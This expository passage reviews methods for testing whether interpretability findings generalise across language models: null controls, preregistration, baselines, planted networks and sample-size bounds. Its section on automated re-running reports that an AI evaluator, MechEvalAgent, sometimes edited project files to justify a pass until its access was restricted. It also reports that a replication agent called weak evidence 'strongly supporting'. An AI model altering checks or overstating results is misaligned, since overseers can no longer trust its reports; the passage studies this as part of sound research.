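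In *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), a test based on similarity and reconstruction accepted 12 of 20 deliberately wrong mappings between representations on Pythia models. An intervention test rejected all 20 and accepted the correct mapping in all four settings. In a separate experiment, the researchers assigned a meaning to an SAE latent if it fired unusually often before a particular token. This rule rejected all 16 fake latents, but ablation confirmed the meaning of only 45% of the real latents that passed and could be evaluated, compared with 0.5% for matched controls.

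Finally, the team publishes the result for every model on its original list, including non-matches and unclear cases. This prevents selective reporting but makes the paper longer and less tidy. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026), a study of how language models hold intermediate values, lists the status and outcome of each analysis. One preregistered comparison was "unclear" because a gain of 6.4 points fell short of the 8.25 required, and another could not be scored because its sanity check failed. Li similarly reports that the third planned comparison, which was meant to test whether matched latents keep their names, produced no answer because the image annotations named too few of the latents.

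### Preregistration and replication so far

Preregistration means recording hypotheses and analyses before seeing the data. The field has a few examples, including Chen's study of label scores. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026) tested a prediction about the geometry around SAE latents in Gemma and found the opposite. Its authors had fixed the decision rule in advance, so they could not change the measure afterwards to fit the result. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026), which studies Mamba-2, preregistered its main interventions and added a comparison with Pythia in a dated amendment before running the comparison. After repeating 102 of their measurements on different text, its authors reclassified a finding about line breaks as a property of the original dataset.

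None of these is a preregistered test of whether a named component exists in a list of new models. There also appears to be no registered replication of an interpretability finding, meaning a replication whose plan reviewers approve before anyone collects the data. In the closest example, Huang repeated their own experiment on a larger scale, under a plan fixed beforehand. Huang's five heads had seemed to matter somewhat more for copying than for arithmetic (p = 0.078), but the evidence weakened in the rerun (p = 0.274). Lan and colleagues mention one organisation, Second Look Research, that aims to publish open-source replications of interpretability and AI safety research.

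### What beating each baseline shows

The team also needs to know how many matches its method would produce if the models shared no component. The baselines below are ordered roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Baseline | What beating it shows |
|---|---|
| Shuffled inputs | the two models' responses to the same text correspond in some way |
| Rotated neurons | single units match better than random mixtures of units |
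| Untrained networks | training contributed to the match |
| Networks trained on another task | the match depends on what the networks learned to do |

The order is only approximate because the baselines test different things. Two models with no matching neurons might still share a subspace that untrained networks lack. They would then beat the third baseline but not the second. For heads, the team could replace rotated neurons with random mixtures of the heads' outputs in a layer.

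The first three take little compute. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that shuffles and rotations need at most one extra pass through the model, and that 20 random copies are enough for a p-value of 1/21, just under 0.05. The fourth usually requires training new networks, but it can rule out explanations that the others leave open. Oh and colleagues found that most neurons in their models write to the residual stream in a direction opposed to the one that activates them. This pattern did not form when they trained networks on the same tokens in shuffled order, so it depends on word order, not just on training or vocabulary. A search that still reported induction heads in networks trained on shuffled text would be detecting something else.

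### Planted answers

Researchers can also test a method on networks whose mechanism they already know because they built it in. Sun and Toneva wrote their six algorithms in RASP, a programming language whose programs translate into transformers. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small networks to follow one of two rules. Researchers can use both kinds of network to check whether a method reports a match where there is none.

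For induction heads, the most useful planted network would contain a head that passes the test without doing induction. If every test sequence repeats after exactly 50 tokens, a head that always looks back 49 positions will get a perfect prefix-matching score, whatever the tokens are. If it also copies the token it finds, it meets both parts of the usual definition. The team could build 50 such networks and run the search on them with varied distances between repeats, which should expose the fake heads. If the search accepted none of the 50 networks, its false-match rate for this kind of fake would be below about 6%, with 95% confidence.

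Altered copies of a real component can serve the same purpose. Li made copies of each SAE that kept every latent's direction but swapped which inputs activate which latents. No pair passed the test, although the directions matched perfectly, so the test detects a difference that matching by direction would miss. A method that fails on planted networks is unreliable, but because these networks are usually cleaner than ones trained on ordinary text, a method that succeeds on them may still fail on a large language model.

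### How many models

Suppose a component exists in a share p of all models of some kind. The chance of finding it in all n of a random sample is pⁿ. The lowest share compatible with a perfect record, at 95% confidence, is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

lowest share = 0.05^(1/n)

The table also gives limits for imperfect records, which need a longer calculation.

| Models with the component | True share could be as low as |
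|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 55% |
| 20 of 20 | 86% |
| 19 of 20 | 78% |
| 25 of 25 | 89% |
| 20 of 25 | 62% |
| 59 of 59 | 95% |

Studies commonly use five seeds. For example, *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports that the same six of sixteen heads mattered most in all five training runs of a network that classifies particle jets. The paper rightly calls this a first piece of evidence. Finding a component in five out of five runs would not be surprising even if it were missing from 40% of runs in general, since all five would still contain it about 8% of the time.

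These limits assume that the test never reports a false match. If it wrongly finds the component in a share q of the models that lack it, then

true share = (observed share − q) ÷ (1 − q)

If q is 5%, the limit for 20 of 20 barely changes, from 86% to 85%. If q is 76%, the rate for a search through 144 heads with a 1% error rate each, the limit drops to about 40%. Matches in five out of five models would then be little evidence that the component is common, because that would happen about a quarter of the time even if no model had it.

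The models must also be independent draws from the population that the claim is about. Researchers can generalize from twenty seeds of one architecture to further seeds of that architecture, but not to other designs. If models B to Z are five seeds from each of five families, and seeds within a family always agree, the effective sample size is five, and the limit for a perfect record falls from 89% back to 55%.

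### Re-running published work automatically

Checking earlier findings by hand is slow, which is one reason to automate it. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (February 2026) introduced MechEvalAgent, an AI system that reads an interpretability project's report, runs its code and fills in a checklist. They tried it on 30 projects. An AI agent had produced 20 of these, including ten replications of known results such as induction heads. People had written the other ten, including the GPT-2 study of universal neurons.

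Of the projects, 93.3% failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80% failed at least one coherence check (whether the plan, code and conclusions agree). These figures are not rates of false findings, because a check counted as failed if it failed in any of three runs, and the reproducibility checks included whether the code was redundant. On average, code-quality checks failed 60% of the time, but checks of whether the experiment could be replicated failed only 13.3% of the time.

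Human experts found 87 failures in the same projects. MechEvalAgent found 67 of them and 51 others. It typically took less than 30 minutes to evaluate a project by an AI agent and about an hour for one by people, while the experts took 2.2 hours on average. But the experts were three of the paper's authors, and only one of them reviewed each project. In early runs, the system sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass, so Bai and colleagues restricted its access.

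An AI agent asked to replicate the indirect-object circuit concluded that its evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis, although the circuit it tested retained −4.2% of the model's performance. This failure looks like the bias that blinding is meant to prevent. Bai and colleagues suspect that such agents may be repeating published conclusions from their training data.

Only 10% of projects failed a check of whether their findings generalise. This is weak evidence of universality, because a finding could pass with one successful example on a new model, and the system had up to three attempts to find a suitable model or dataset. Automated re-running is better suited to checking the evidence from the original model than to testing whether a component exists in other models.

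### Room for exploration

Strict protocols could discourage the open-ended work that produced most of the field's findings. For example, researchers could not have preregistered a hypothesis about high-low frequency detectors, because nobody expected them. Lan and colleagues want common standards but agree that a new field benefits from starting without them, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its statistical framework.

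Researchers can meet this objection by labelling each analysis. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* distinguishes preregistered analyses, later analyses with a rule written before the result, exploratory analyses and pilots. Researchers can also test exploratory findings on new data. After the planned comparisons, Li thought of a better way to predict which latents would pass, labelled it post hoc, and tried it on a second sample of latents, where it again made fewer errors than the planned rule. Fixed thresholds can even lead to discoveries. McCann says he came to the idea that models differ by a rotation because his earlier account clearly missed such a threshold.

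A harder problem is that a fixed description may be slightly wrong. Mamba stores a repeated pair one position later than the induction-head account predicts, so it would count as a non-match under a strict protocol even though the algorithm is similar. The team could then write a broader description, but would need new models to test it on. Small networks are easy to train from new seeds, but independently developed families of large models are much scarcer, and each revision uses some of them up.
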